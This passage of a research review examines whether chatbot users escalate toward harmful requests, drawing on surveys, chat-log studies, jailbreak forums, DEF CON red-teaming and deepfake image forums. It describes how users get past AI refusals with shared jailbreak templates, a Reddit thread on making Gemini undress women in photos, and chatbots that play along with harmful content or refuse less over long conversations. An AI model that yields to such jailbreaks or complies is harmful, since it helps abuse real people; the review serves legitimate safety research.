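*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI and Microsoft may train their models on users' chats unless users opt out, whereas until September 2025 Anthropic could do so only if users opted in. Research that Grosse and Ebert reviewed suggests that many users may not know that companies can train on their chats, or that users can sometimes refuse.

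People who know what a chatbot can read don't necessarily behave much differently. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarizes a study of chatbots in group chats on services such as Discord and WhatsApp. Many participants underestimated what the bots could read, especially deleted messages and data about who wrote and when. But even well-informed users typically kept using the bots because they found them useful.

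Reminders during the chat may have more effect. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) tested a chatbot with an added privacy panel, and seven participants said they had become more careful about what they submitted. One had begun to remove or fake private details before sending a prompt. The participants reported these changes themselves, shortly after a study about privacy.

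All of this evidence concerns personal information, so whether awareness of logging reduces harmful requests remains an open question. A user who wants a threatening message and remembers the logs might drop the request, or he might leave out the victim's name and ask anyway. If the South Korean law worked partly as a reminder, a reminder about logs could also have an effect, even if nothing else changes.

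### What still requires a group

The best-supported part of deindividuation theory, that people take more liberties when they don't expect to answer for them, also applies to private chat. The coin experiment extends this idea, because people behaved better in front of a person even when nobody could punish them. The theory's account of losing oneself in a group doesn't apply, since a private chat has no group. Suler's account of online disinhibition applies in part, because several of its factors, such as invisibility, don't depend on a crowd.

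SIDE also applies only in part to one-to-one chats. Hiding members' faces can strengthen a group's influence on them only when other members are present, so this effect doesn't occur in a one-to-one chat. The group's norms can still influence a member in a private chat. The strategic part of the model applies to the provider, but only when the user is thinking about the provider.

Imitation, competition and applause require other people. A member of a jailbreak forum gets no praise for what he produces in a private chat until he posts it to the forum.

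## Do individual users move from harmless to harmful requests?

Many ordinary users have tried to make a chatbot do something it had refused. Finding out whether they go on to make more harmful requests is harder, because it requires following the same people over time. Researchers have begun to do this with chat logs, but they have tracked what people use chatbots for and how they word their messages, not how harmful their requests are.

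### How common is limit-testing?

The best estimate comes from the British survey by Grosse and Ebert. In June and July 2024, they screened 3,270 adults, matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and found that 36% used a chatbot at least weekly. After discarding careless responses, they had full answers from 906 of these regular users.

They asked each person whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused to answer or to do a task and, if so, whether the person had ever tried to get the refused output anyway.

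| Answer | People | Share of the 834 who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Had never met a refusal | 483 | 57.9% |
| Had met one but never tried to get past it | 107 | 12.8% |
| Had tried once | 114 | 13.7% |
| Had tried more than once | 117 | 14.0% |
| Had met one but gave no clear answer about trying | 13 | 1.6% |

In total, 231 people had tried, or 28% of those who answered and about a quarter of all 906. Since just over a third of adults were regular users, this comes to roughly one British adult in ten. Their three main reasons were entertainment, exploring limits and seeking information, and 103 of the 231 gave more than one.

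About two-thirds of the people who had been refused had tried to get past the refusal. Trying again therefore seems to be a normal reaction, at least among people who remember being refused.

The 28% is self-reported and could be too low, because some people forget and others may not want to admit it even in an anonymous survey. The order of the questions also excluded anyone who worded requests so carefully that the chatbot never refused, which could include some of the most practiced users.

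The broad definition of jailbreaking raises the figure. One respondent had persisted because the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request. Grosse and Ebert counted that person the same way as someone who pastes in a jailbreak from a forum, and they suggest that "exploring a new technology" may better describe most cases.

Chat logs give a much lower figure for a narrower kind of jailbreaking. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million conversations by offering free access to the models behind ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to have their chats published. The seven most prominent jailbreak prompts in the data, many of which people had copied from the internet, appeared 9,845 times but came from at most 1,297 of 204,736 internet addresses, or 0.6%. The count misses jailbreaks that people wrote themselves, and WildChat's users weren't a sample of the British public.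 Even so, the difference suggests that most of the people in the 28% were doing something milder than using a ready-made jailbreak.

The survey did not show that experience with chatbots leads people toward jailbreaking. The newest and the longest-standing users had both tried it more often than those in between, and in a regression, neither experience nor any other measured factor reliably predicted it. The survey did not record how harmful the requests were.

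### Do people's habits change over months?

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so most of these people were probably new to it. They also sampled similar numbers of people at each level of activity, from one active day to 50 or more, because a simple random sample would have contained few heavy users. They then used a language model to label each conversation by purpose and subject, and compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last.

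In a separate random sample of about 1,000 Copilot conversations a day, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, while requests to write something rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Users' sentences also became longer.

Individual users barely changed. Their sentences grew only 6% to 10% longer over their history. The corresponding changes in the whole population were about three times as large, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large.

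Most of the overall change came from new users. Hicke and Tomlinson grouped people who were active for only one to four days by when they started, and found that later arrivals behaved differently from earlier ones, which reflects selection rather than a change in individuals. Heavy users also differed from light users from their first conversations, so comparing experienced and inexperienced users would have wrongly suggested that experience had changed them.

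A rise in harmful requests across a site likewise doesn't show that individual users moved toward them. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined more than 40 million images on CivitAI, a website where people share AI image models and the images they make with them. The share the site rated as adult rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Existing members may have moved on to sexual images, but people who already wanted such images may also have joined or posted more than everyone else. An adult rating also doesn't mean that an image harms anyone.

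The Copilot study is good evidence that habits are stable, but it didn't measure harm. A birthday poem and a threatening letter would both count as writing tasks. Averages can also hide large changes in a small group of users. If 1% of users went from making no harmful requests to making them half the time, the average rate across users would rise by only half a percentage point. Hicke and Tomlinson themselves warn that users may have changed in different directions that the averages don't show.

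*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found similar stability in how 7,955 users worded about 140,000 WildChat conversations. The study separated the task in each opening message from the general phrasing around it. People settled on their phrasing within a handful of conversations and were much more likely to reuse wording they had used early on. They began to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to the newer GPT-4, so a change in the product can disrupt habits.

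Stable phrasing doesn't rule out escalation. A user who begins every message with "Please write me a short" could move from asking for limericks to asking for threats. Zhu and colleagues also say that their data can't establish what causes users' habits.

WildChat is also poorly suited to this question because its users had no accounts, so researchers have to treat each hashed IP address, a scrambled code for an internet connection, as one person. If a mother asks for recipes and her son later asks for pornography over the same connection, the log will seem to show one person escalating. If the son then switches to his phone's connection, he will look like a new user, and researchers will miss any escalation from his earlier requests.

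To remove shared networks from their WildChat analysis, Hicke and Tomlinson discarded IP addresses with more than 161 conversations and those linked to more than three countries, states or languages. This removed about 677,000 conversations, possibly including those of some very heavy users.

Hicke and Tomlinson's WildChat results probably couldn't have revealed a move toward harmful requests, because the version of the dataset they used seems to have excluded toxic conversations. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) describes a public version without toxic conversations that contains nearly 3.2 million conversations. That is almost exactly the total that Hicke and Tomlinson kept and discarded.

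*Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) concluded that toxicity was stable over time for most of the accounts that had posted toxic comments. Toxic comments made up a median of 2.9% of what these accounts posted. That stability fits the evidence from chatbots that habits persist, but the study concerns insults to other people, and a minority of accounts could still have become much worse.

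### Why do some chat logs contain more harmful requests?

If anonymity encourages harmful requests, they should be more common on services that don't require an account. Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool, which labels sexual, hateful, violent and similar content, to compare WildChat with other collections of chats. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) later applied an OpenAI moderation tool to 142,808 conversations that people had made public.

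| Dataset | Where the conversations came from | User messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | A free chatbot that required no account | 6.05% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | A website for trying out and comparing models | 3.08% |
| ShareChat | Public links to chats with five commercial chatbots | 2.9% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT conversations that users shared | 0.16% |

WildChat has the highest rate, about twice that of LMSYS-Chat-1M. But not requiring an account may have attracted different people rather than changed anyone's behavior. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) suggests that free access without a login may have drawn people with low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to test its limits with explicit or prohibited content.

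A modest difference in who turned up would be enough to explain the gap. Suppose the tool flags a hypothetical 1% of ordinary users' messages and 30% of limit-testers' messages. The overall rate would be 3.08% if limit-testers sent about 7% of all messages and 6.05% if they sent about 17%, even with no change in how either kind of user behaves.

People also choose which conversations to share. They are probably less willing to share a request for an erotic story than one for a recipe, so the shared datasets likely understate how often users make sexual requests. The figures from the two shared datasets differ by a factor of 18, so something other than anonymity must have a large effect on them. The moderation tool may have changed between the two analyses, and the conversations come from different periods and services.

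A few people can also dominate a log. Gupta and colleagues found that 34% of WildChat's English conversations involved requests for fiction, including roleplay and erotica, but 2% of the users who requested fiction produced more than 80% of those conversations. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share involving fiction fell to 7.1%.

Some of these heavy users asked for nearly the same story again and again, sometimes for months. One asked for a time-travel romance about a news editor in more than 30 conversations, adding a magical scarf in one version and a meeting with the heroine's father in another.

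"Toxic" is a poor substitute for "harmful" in these comparisons. Sexual content accounted for 88.51% of the user messages that the moderation tool flagged in WildChat, and about 71% of the English conversations labeled toxic were requests for fiction, according to Gupta and colleagues' figures. An erotic story about invented characters may break a provider's rules without hurting anyone, while a polite request for help finding an ex-girlfriend's new address might not be flagged. The gap between WildChat and the other datasets may largely reflect how many people wanted erotic stories.

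### Can one request lead to the next?

Most people who change over months presumably do so in particular conversations, and psychologists have long known that a small step can make a larger one more likely. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) describes a classic experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, who asked some people for a small favor and, three days later, asked everyone in the study to let researchers visit their homes. Of those who had done the favor, 52.8% agreed to the visit, compared with 33.3% of those who had agreed to the favor but hadn't carried it out, 27.8% of those who had only become familiar with the researchers, and 22.2% of those the researchers hadn't contacted before.

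A common explanation for the foot-in-the-door effect is commitment, meaning that people who have done a small thing start to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things, and then act accordingly.

Freedman and Fraser's participants responded to someone else's requests, whereas a chatbot user makes the requests and the model responds. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found that models become less likely to refuse over long simulated conversations, but this doesn't show how people's behavior changes.

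Commitment could still affect the user. Someone who has asked for a cruel joke about a colleague may find it easier to ask for a cruel message to send her, because they have already treated her as a target. This is plausible, but the foot-in-the-door experiment supports it only indirectly, because its participants were asked to do something for a stranger, while chatbot users are pursuing something they want.

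Sometimes the chatbot escalates before the user does. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) analyzed Reddit posts by users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. A small group of users complained that the characters made conversations sexual when the users didn't want that. Far more complained that the characters weren't sexual enough, and some asked other Reddit users how to get around the filters.

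*Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) analyzed conversations with companion chatbots that users had shared, and found that the user was usually the first to introduce harmful content. The chatbots tended to match what users wrote, played along in 45% to 70% of cases and rarely refused. An enthusiastic reply may encourage a user to go further, but the study didn't test this because it measured how chatbots responded to users. People who share their conversations may also choose unusually dramatic ones.

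Yan and colleagues also found that users whose messages were more toxic tended to get more toxic replies on all five services they studied. They compared averages across whole conversations, so the pattern could arise because models pick up toxic language from users, because users pick it up from models, or because some topics bring it out in both.

Refusals could end an escalating conversation or provoke the user to persist. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied how people feel about different kinds of refusal. They asked 480 participants to imagine making requests with harmless or malicious motives. For example, one person might want classic jokes for a coffee-table book, and another, jokes to use against a particular group. Participants then read and rated a prepared reply.

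Partial compliance, in which the model gave general information but no actionable details, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Participants liked full compliance best, even when imagining a malicious motive. The motive made almost no difference to their ratings.

A partial answer might satisfy a curious person and end the conversation. It might also lead to another request, because it gives the user something specific to ask about. The partial answers in Zheng and colleagues' experiment didn't mention that anything was missing, so a user could ask for more detail without realizing that he was trying to get past a restriction. These possibilities matter more now that some models, including GPT-5, are trained to favor partial help over flat refusals. But participants in the experiment rated single replies in imagined situations, so the results can't show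 what users would have typed next.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested repeated refusals in an experiment with 599 people, who each judged 18 exchanges with an AI system. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they recognized that the false answers were less accurate. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. The system refused because it supposedly lacked reliable information, so people may react differently when they are refused for making a harmful request, which implies they have done something wrong.

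Neither experiment measured whether frustrated users go on to make more harmful requests. The British survey suggests that many people try again after a refusal, but trying again doesn't necessarily mean asking for something more harmful.

A provider could test this by randomly varying how a model responds to borderline requests, then scoring how harmful each user's next message is. It would have to keep replies within safe limits and account for users who left in its analysis. If it ignored them and flat refusals had driven away casual users, the remaining messages would come mainly from determined users, and refusals would seem to make users' requests more harmful.

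### Has anyone tested identifiability directly?

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to be identifiable or anonymous to an AI provider and then measured how harmful their requests were. The claim that anonymity leads people to make more harmful requests to chatbots therefore rests on evidence from other settings.

Some experiments come close to testing this. *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025) randomly assigned people to groups of four whose members had either profiles with names, avatars and pronouns or animal pseudonyms. It studied how groups reason together and didn't measure harmful prompts. It also varied whether participants were anonymous to each other, not whether they were anonymous to the AI provider.

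*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment on real attempts to find harmful material through Ahmia, a search engine for dark web sites, which are reachable only through software that hides users' locations. For 70 days in late 2025, anyone who searched for one of 1,281 banned terms related to child sexual abuse material saw one of eight warnings or a neutral message. The site showed the same message to everyone on most days and a random one on every tenth day. As the title indicates, the content of the warnings increased help-seeking. The experiment varied the message and not how identifiable people were, but it shows that researchers can run experiments on people who are already looking for illegal material, without asking anyone to look for it.

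An AI provider could combine these designs by reminding some account holders, chosen at random, that their chats are linked to their identity. This would test awareness of being identifiable rather than identification itself, since the provider would know who both groups were. Testing identification would require making randomly chosen new users verify their identity, and some would leave instead.

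Existing logs would allow a weaker but still useful test. Suppose a provider starts verifying identities in one country but not in a similar one. It could take everyone who had used the service for several months beforehand and compare each person's requests before and after the change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that harmful requests fall from 2.0% to 1.4% among people in the first country and from 2.0% to 1.8% in the second. The estimated effect of verification would be

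(1.4 − 2.0) − (1.8 − 2.0) = −0.4 percentage points.

Subtracting the second country's change removes trends that affected both countries, such as a new model or a fad. Cho and Kim used this method, called difference-in-differences, to study swearing on South Korean forums.

The provider would need to calculate this only for people who used the service in both periods, and report separately on those who left. If the users who made the most harmful requests quit rather than verify their identities, the overall rate would fall without anyone's behavior improving. Comparing their earlier requests with those of the people who stayed would show how much of the fall came from their leaving.

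The same approach could help study group influence. A provider could find when an account first used a prompt circulating on a jailbreak forum, then compare the person's requests in the months before and after. If the requests were already becoming more harmful before that date, the forum would be a less likely cause. A sudden change afterward would suggest more strongly that the forum played a role, though the person's interests might have changed before they found the prompt.

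A provider would need to give each request two scores, one for how harmful it was and one for how hard the user was trying to get around a refusal. It would have to look beyond the average, since a few people whose requests became much worse could matter more than thousands whose requests stayed the same. Hicke and Tomlinson have shown that a company can follow thousands of accounts, label their conversations automatically and publish only combined figures. A provider could add a measure of harm to that method, but its logs wouldn't show what people asked for after moving to another service or to a model on their own computer.

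## What do jailbreak communities do to what their members ask for?

A provider can tell from its logs that an account has used a prompt from a jailbreak forum, but not what the account's owner read or posted there. Researchers who study the forums can see what members post, but very little of what the same people type to AI systems in private. As a result, we know a fair amount about what these communities reward and almost nothing about whether their members go on to make more harmful requests.

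### Members, visitors and well-known names

Jailbreak communities meet on several platforms. One of the largest was r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a Reddit forum with about 13,500 members in 2023 and a reported 229,000 by December 2025, when Reddit closed it. A similar forum for Anthropic's Claude models has 37,000 visitors a week but only 148 contributions, according to Ackles and Whitson's *Blind Compliance* (2026). With 250 visitors for every contribution, most people there only read, and many may just be looking for a prompt that works. The social identity model (SIDE) applies only to people who identify with the group, so it probably doesn't cover many of these visitors.

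Jailbreak communities give status mainly to people who produce working jailbreaks, many of whom are hobbyists. One of the best known uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator. He appeared on the podcast Latent Space with his voice disguised, alongside a co-founder of a 40,000-member server on Discord, a service that hosts semi-private chat groups. Pliny hides his legal identity, but he has a reputation to protect. Less famous members want attention too. One person who wrote a 2023 jailbreak told Business Insider that it was a fun way to find out whether the filters would fail and how popular the post would become.

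Members often talk about AI companies as censors. They describe "freeing" a model, much as iPhone owners once talked about freeing their phones. Latent Space's introduction to the episode equates some safety measures with lobotomizing models. Ackles and Whitson object to the phone comparison because a jailbreak doesn't uncover a "true" model that the company has hidden. But someone who accepts the comparison can see getting past a refusal as a good deed, whatever the model then produces.

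Groups that resent a company's rules may still have rules of their own. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) describes users of OpenAI's video app Sora who treated its filters as puzzles and shared their solutions. The same users told each other off for crossing ethical lines. Many of their complaints were about unclear and changing rules rather than moderation itself.

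### Who agreed to an interview?

Inie and colleagues, whose interviews give the fullest account of the early jailbreakers, described jailbreaking as limit-seeking, non-malicious and a team effort. One interviewee said that perhaps a dozen people on Twitter kept reworking each other's ideas, and compared this to improvised comedy. Another turned jailbreaking into a game for friends and family, with goals ranging from getting ideas for crimes to learning how to raise the dead. A third wanted the public to see that OpenAI's chief executive did not have his models under control.

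Harmful requests were therefore part of the fun from the beginning. Someone who asks for a drug recipe in order to win a game has made a harmful request, even if they would never cook the drug.

The finding that nobody meant harm partly reflects how Inie and colleagues chose their interviewees. They recruited people who posted openly and asked each one to suggest others, so the sample came from one network of acquaintances. The interviewees also had good reasons to make a respectable impression. Their employers included Microsoft, Google and several universities, and one interviewee openly hoped that jailbreaking would lead to a job. Another who had talked about subjugating the models later asked the researchers not to attach a name to the remark.

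The interviewees were also nearly all men. The team approached twelve people who weren't men, and four agreed to take part. In the British survey by Grosse and Ebert, men were only slightly more likely than women to have tried to get past a refusal, so the interviewees did not reflect the gender mix of people who try.

The interviews are believable evidence about a small, sociable and fairly professional circle in the weeks after ChatGPT's release, but we can't learn much from them about the members of a forum with 229,000 accounts three years later.

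### Approval for whatever works

The website Jailbreak Chat shows most clearly what these communities approve of. Its founder, Alex Albert, collected jailbreaks from Reddit and elsewhere and added some of his own. Visitors could submit more and vote on how well each one worked (Fortune, 2023). Albert also started a newsletter that soon had several thousand followers.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the voting from archived copies of the site. Logged-in users could vote a prompt up if it worked and down if it didn't, and the site ranked prompts by upvotes minus downvotes. The prompts were general-purpose, with a blank for the user's own request. One voter might have tested a prompt with a rude joke and another with a threat to a neighbor, but their votes counted equally.

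This kind of approval can increase harm without changing what anyone asks for. For example, one person might write a jailbreak for fun and post it. A stranger who has wanted help with a threatening letter for months, and has always been refused, copies it and gets the letter. The jailbreak's author hasn't asked for anything harmful, and the stranger is making the same request as before, but now it succeeds.

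Approval could also influence what members ask for, because proving that a jailbreak works means showing output the model would normally refuse. Ackles and Whitson describe a Reddit post that advertised one jailbreak with examples of malware, instructions for making drugs and weapons, and pornography involving public figures. As companies relax their milder restrictions, members may have to ask for worse things to prove the same skill, but nobody seems to have measured whether the examples people post have become more harmful. Drug recipes were already a standard test when Inie and colleagues did their interviews.

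### A year of shared prompts

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of what these communities share. It covers 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, identified mostly by the tags users gave them.

The 131 "jailbreak communities" that the study is known for finding are clusters of similarly worded prompts, not groups of people. The researchers calculated how similar the wording of each prompt was to that of every other, then used software to sort the prompts into clusters. Network analysis calls such clusters "communities", but the people who wrote the prompts in a cluster may never have spoken to each other.

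About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread and adapt a jailbreak when it works and drop it when it doesn't. Much of the discussion under the posts was about whether the prompts worked.

Most accounts that shared a jailbreak did so only once (632 of 803). But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days. They averaged nine jailbreaks each and together contributed close to a fifth of the total. The most productive account posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days.

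Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of the jailbreaks. From September, websites such as FlowGPT, where users publish and discover prompts, supplied more than 75%. Shen and colleagues interpret this as a change in users' habits, but different people may have been posting. The account totals they list for each source add up to 838, only 35 more than the 803 separate accounts they counted, so at most 35 accounts appeared in more than one place. Some people surely used different names on different sites, but the data don't show many users moving from Reddit to FlowGPT.

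Some members tried to stop prompts from spreading. One family of prompts, designed to elicit unethical answers, took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. In the Discord comments, people asked others to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. Even when writing to each other, these members were apparently concerned that the company might see the prompts.

Much of this is now out of date. By November 2023, about 71% of the prompts the team tested worked less than a tenth of the time on OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. Jailbreak Chat has closed. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, which covers work by the threat-intelligence group Open Measures, reports that jailbreaking is now a trade as well as a hobby. Open Measures researcher Ryan Aliapoulios says that a once niche interest now extends across 4chan, Discord and Telegram,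 and that each platform has its own role. People who sell jailbreaks or stolen data do it for money, a motive that barely appears in the 2022 interviews.

### Do jailbreakers talk to chatbots differently?

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, compared jailbreak communities with ordinary users. They measured features such as length, vocabulary variety and readability across six public datasets containing about 2.2 million conversations in all. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than normal conversations, and 94% of the comparisons between datasets showed small or negligible differences.

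However, none of the data came from a jailbreak forum. The "communities" were participants in two exercises at a hacker convention and users of ShareGPT, a site that invited people to post their wildest ChatGPT conversations. ShareGPT is an odd choice because its users' messages had drawn far fewer moderation flags than WildChat's. Creo and colleagues read a sample from these three sources and found that most of the conversations weren't jailbreak attempts.

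They also defined a jailbreak by its tone. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's words and the model's reply as toxic, and as a failed attempt if only the user's words were rated toxic. Together, these two groups made up about 5% of conversations. This method counts an exchange of insults with a chatbot as a successful jailbreak but treats a polite request for help poisoning someone as a normal conversation.

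Creo and colleagues could use only WildChat to look for change over time, because the other datasets had no dates or covered only short periods. The toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same. The models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which the team attributes to updates by OpenAI. A randomly chosen reply from after the change would be less toxic than one from before it about 61% of the time, ignoring ties.

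These results are averages over messages from the general public. They are evidence against the idea that chatbot users as a whole were becoming more aggressive in 2023, but they can't show what happened to people who joined a jailbreak forum.

### The same requests at a hacker convention

The two exercises took place at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention, in 2023 and 2024. Attendees of its AI Village tried to make language models fail, and the organizers collected the results for research. A DEF CON participant might type the same words as a forum member, but the participant treats a dangerous answer as a flaw to report, while the forum member may want to show it off or use it.

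A community can also reward people for getting past safeguards without rewarding harmful requests, if someone chooses a harmless target. In HackAPrompt, a global competition that Inie and colleagues describe, the aim at nearly every level was to make a model print a boast in hacker slang. Contestants had to overcome restrictions, as forum members do, but they could win without producing harmful text.

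The DEF CON data are one hint that the setting matters. Creo and colleagues found some of their largest differences between the two exercises, even though both drew on the AI Village. Typical conversation length differed more between them than between most pairs of unrelated datasets. A change in the task could explain this, though different people may also have attended.

Harmful prompts from such an event don't show what participants want, because the organizers asked for them, just as Zimbardo asked the hooded students to give shocks. The exercises also can't show that a reporting norm makes anyone more careful, because people who travel to a convention to find flaws were probably inclined to report them anyway.

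### Where did the members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak go?

Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak in mid-December 2025 without warning its members, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). The notice on the page cited Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. Some users speculated that Reddit was protecting its data-sharing deals with AI firms.

*Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) summarizes a WIRED investigation that found a Reddit thread where users traded ways of getting Google's Gemini to undress women in photographs. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked for a version with her in a bikini, and another user made one. Reddit removed the request and the image after WIRED alerted it. A spokesperson said that Reddit's rules prohibit non-consensual intimate media and that it had banned the forum. Mwende doesn't name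 the forum, but *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (Shopifreaks, 2025), a short newsletter item also covering the story, identifies it as r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

The two explanations don't quite match. A ban for non-consensual sexual imagery would normally come under a different rule, and the spokesperson, as reported, didn't say that the thread was the reason for the ban. The thread shows that at least some people in the community wanted to use jailbreaks against real women and found others willing to help, but it can't show how common this was among 229,000 members or whether the two users had ever been content with harmless requests.

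Evidence on where members went after the forum closed is poor. PiunikaWeb reported that Discord servers were filling up with former members, but gave no figures or source. The Claude forum was busy in late 2026, but nobody has shown that its visitors came from the closed forum.

Earlier bans give some idea of what to expect. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) reviews research on the hate forums that Reddit closed in 2015. Many of their users left Reddit, and those who stayed used much less hate speech there. When two other communities, The_Donald and Incels, moved to their own websites, they lost participants, but some of their content became more extreme.

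A group can become more extreme after a ban even if none of its members do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of a forum's 1,000 members want harmful output. After a ban, 80 of those 100 move to a private server, along with 180 of the other 900. People who want harmful output now make up 31% of the group instead of 10%, although there are fewer of them and nobody has changed. The casual members who moved would then be in more extreme company, which under SIDE could change the norm they follow and lead them to escalate later.

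### Which theory fits?

From the outside, these communities' behavior seems to fit SIDE better than deindividuation. Members work hard at beating the filter, which the group admires. They credit each other, refine prompts for months and hide them from companies, and none of this suggests that they have lost their self-awareness. One of Inie's interviewees did describe a trance of trial and error that could last an hour or two, but he was absorbed in the model and had no crowd around him.

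This isn't strong support for SIDE, because nobody has established the norm independently or compared committed members with people who only read. A simpler explanation also accounts for most of the facts. People who enjoy beating filters go where others will applaud them, and they keep their best prompts secret because companies block the ones they find. If so, the forum mainly attracts and equips people, and could have little effect on what they want.

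No published data show members' own requests becoming more harmful over time. Shen and colleagues' study comes closest, because its 28 persistent accounts left dated posts over more than 100 days. But the team tracked how those accounts refined and spread their prompts, not what they asked for, and a prompt template that leaves a blank for the request can't be scored for how harmful the request is.

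The Reddit ban made it possible to test this. It happened on a single day and members didn't expect it, so they couldn't have changed their behavior in advance. OpenAI could do a difference-in-differences comparison around that date, using accounts that had run the forum's prompts. If the forum had been pushing people toward harmful requests, those requests should have become milder, or at least stopped getting worse, among people who lost it and didn't find a replacement. It would be hard to tell who had found one, because a company can't see which Discord servers its customers have joined.

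## How do anonymous image forums turn requesters into makers?

On some internet forums, people post photographs of women and ask other members to make non-consensual sexual images from them. Members with the skill to do this share the results for everyone to see, and some explain their methods. Someone who came to look at images or request one could therefore end up making them. Researchers haven't found escalation of this kind in chat logs or on text jailbreak forums.

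Requesters may become makers because anonymity makes them feel safe, because the group admires makers, or because experienced members teach them. Alternatively, the forum may have little effect, and easier tools may now let people make images they had always wanted.

Many makers run models on their own computers, where no company can refuse a request, so much of this activity isn't adversarial prompting in the strict sense. But the asking, teaching and praising happen in public, so researchers can observe the group directly.

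### Chatting, asking and making

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of who does what. It draws on 282,154 posts from one long-running discussion on 4chan, a message board where people can post without registering, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about sexual AI content, all from June to November 2025.

The researchers labeled 400 of the 4chan posts by role by hand, then trained software to label the rest. Makers, whom they call "genners", share generated images. Educators share guides and tools or answer technical questions. Requesters ask for images or help, and socializers chat, repost and react to what others made. Promoters, who advertise commercial services, appeared mainly on Reddit. About two-thirds of the 3,683 Reddit submissions that mentioned such a service included a referral link, which can earn the poster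 free credits. The team couldn't reliably assign the other roles on Reddit, so its findings about people learning to make images come only from 4chan.

Medeiros and colleagues counted only 62 of 17,702 image requests (0.4%) as fulfilled. They suggest that disappointed requesters may learn to make images themselves or turn to a commercial service.

The 0.4% is probably far too low. About 42% of the requests drew a response, and about 42% of all posts in the discussion contained an image or video, so we would expect many more than 62 requests to have received an image or video. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found that 22.6% of 16,876 requests succeeded on 4chan's board for adult requests over 41 days in early 2026. It counted a request as successful if face recognition matched the person in it to a sexual image or video posted later in the same thread. The gap between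 the two rates may reflect the different methods as well as the different boards, and most requests failed by either measure.

### Do educators create makers?

More than 95% of the 4chan posts had no name attached, so Medeiros and colleagues couldn't tell whether any two of them came from the same person. They instead looked for role changes among the 391 posters who had chosen a name. These people wrote 12,069 posts, about 4% of the total.

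Of the 391, 172 shared generated images at some point. The researchers counted 71 of these as having moved into making because they had first appeared in another role. Of the 71, 40 had interacted with an educator before sharing their first image, which is the basis for the study's best-known figure, that educators are linked to 56.3% of transitions.

The method could easily misclassify an experienced maker as a beginner. The roles describe posts rather than people, and even the most active named maker shared images in only 56% of posts. Someone who had made images for years but whose first post was a comment would count as a socializer who later became a maker. Names are also optional on 4chan, so someone's first image under a name may not have been their first. These errors would make the count of transitions too high. Medeiros and colleagues argue that they undercounted transitions because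 some people had become makers before June, which may also be true.

There is also little direct evidence here of requesters becoming makers. Of the 71 people, 66 started out as socializers, so at most five started out by asking for something. Some of the socializers may have made requests before sharing an image, but the published figures don't show how many.

The 56.3% also lacks a comparison, because we don't know how many of the 219 named posters who never shared an image had interacted with an educator. The table combines the study's real totals with two invented values for that missing number.

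| Posters who never shared an image but had contact with an educator (invented) | Became makers, among those with contact | Became makers, among those without contact |
|---|---|---|
| 123 of 219 | 40 of 163 (25%) | 31 of 127 (24%) |
| 44 of 219 | 40 of 84 (48%) | 31 of 206 (15%) |

The published result doesn't show whether people who had contact with educators were more likely to become makers. If 123 people had contact, it made no visible difference. If only 44 did, they were about three times as likely to become makers as those who had none.

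Even a large difference wouldn't show that educators caused anyone to start. Frequent posters have more chances both to meet an educator and to share an image, and people who have already decided to make images look for someone who can help. In the study's example, a poster asked for a guide, received one and later shared a first image. The guide may well have made that image possible, but the poster wanted to learn before the educator replied.

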